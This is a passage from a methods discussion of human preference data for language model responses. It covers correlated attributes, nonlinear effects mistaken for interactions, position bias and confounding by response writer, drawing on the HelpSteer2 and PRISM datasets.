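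The attribute judgments also make additivity hard to test, because they record which response has more of an attribute but not how much more. Suppose response A is clearer but less correct than response B. An additive judge could choose A when the difference in correctness is small and B when it is large, yet the attribute judgments would be identical. This may explain some of the 18% of choices that the regressions predicted incorrectly. To test part-worths, a researcher would need the level of each attribute in each response.

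### Correlated attributes and different writers

Correlated attributes make all these regressions less precise. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.943, as correctness and helpfulness do in HelpSteer2, estimating their separate weights takes about nine times as many pairs as it would if they were uncorrelated.

Correlation between attributes can also make a nonlinear effect look like an interaction. Suppose correctness and coherence levels almost always match, and preferences are additive, but each step in correctness is worth more than the one before. The product of the two scores is then nearly the same as the square of correctness. A researcher who adds this product to a linear model will find a strong interaction, although the cause is the uneven spacing of the correctness levels. Fitting the part-worth model first prevents this mistake only if enough responses have different levels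 on the two attributes.

Kyrychenko and colleagues faced this problem with reasoning and nuance, which had a correlation of around 0.9, and multiplied them into a single variable. That makes the other estimates more stable, but it assumes a particular way that reasoning and nuance combine.

Differences between response writers are harder to deal with, because they can link length to unrated qualities. Suppose a strong language model writes long answers that are correct and insightful, while a weak one writes long answers that are wrong and repetitive. If nobody has rated insight or repetition, the data will show a preference for long answers among the correct ones and for short answers among the wrong ones, even if readers' preferences are additive over length, correctness, insight and repetition.

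HelpSteer2-Preference may contain differences of this kind. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that people may favor what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Including a constant for position in a regression removes the average effect of both.

The PRISM studies include a separate constant for each language model, in slightly different ways. This removes the average difference in quality between models, but not differences that vary with the prompt, such as one model's skill at explaining science. Comparing responses by the same model removes those differences too. In later turns of the PRISM conversations, where people rated two answers from one model, the effect of length fell from 5.56 points to 1.84. Part of the fall may have other causes, since later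 turns differ from opening messages and two answers by one model probably differ less in length. Still, we would expect a fall if longer answers by different models also tended to be better in ways that the twelve features missed.

Two responses from the same model can still differ in unrated qualities. If a reversal remains after all these adjustments, a researcher can check it with edited versions of the responses that produced it.
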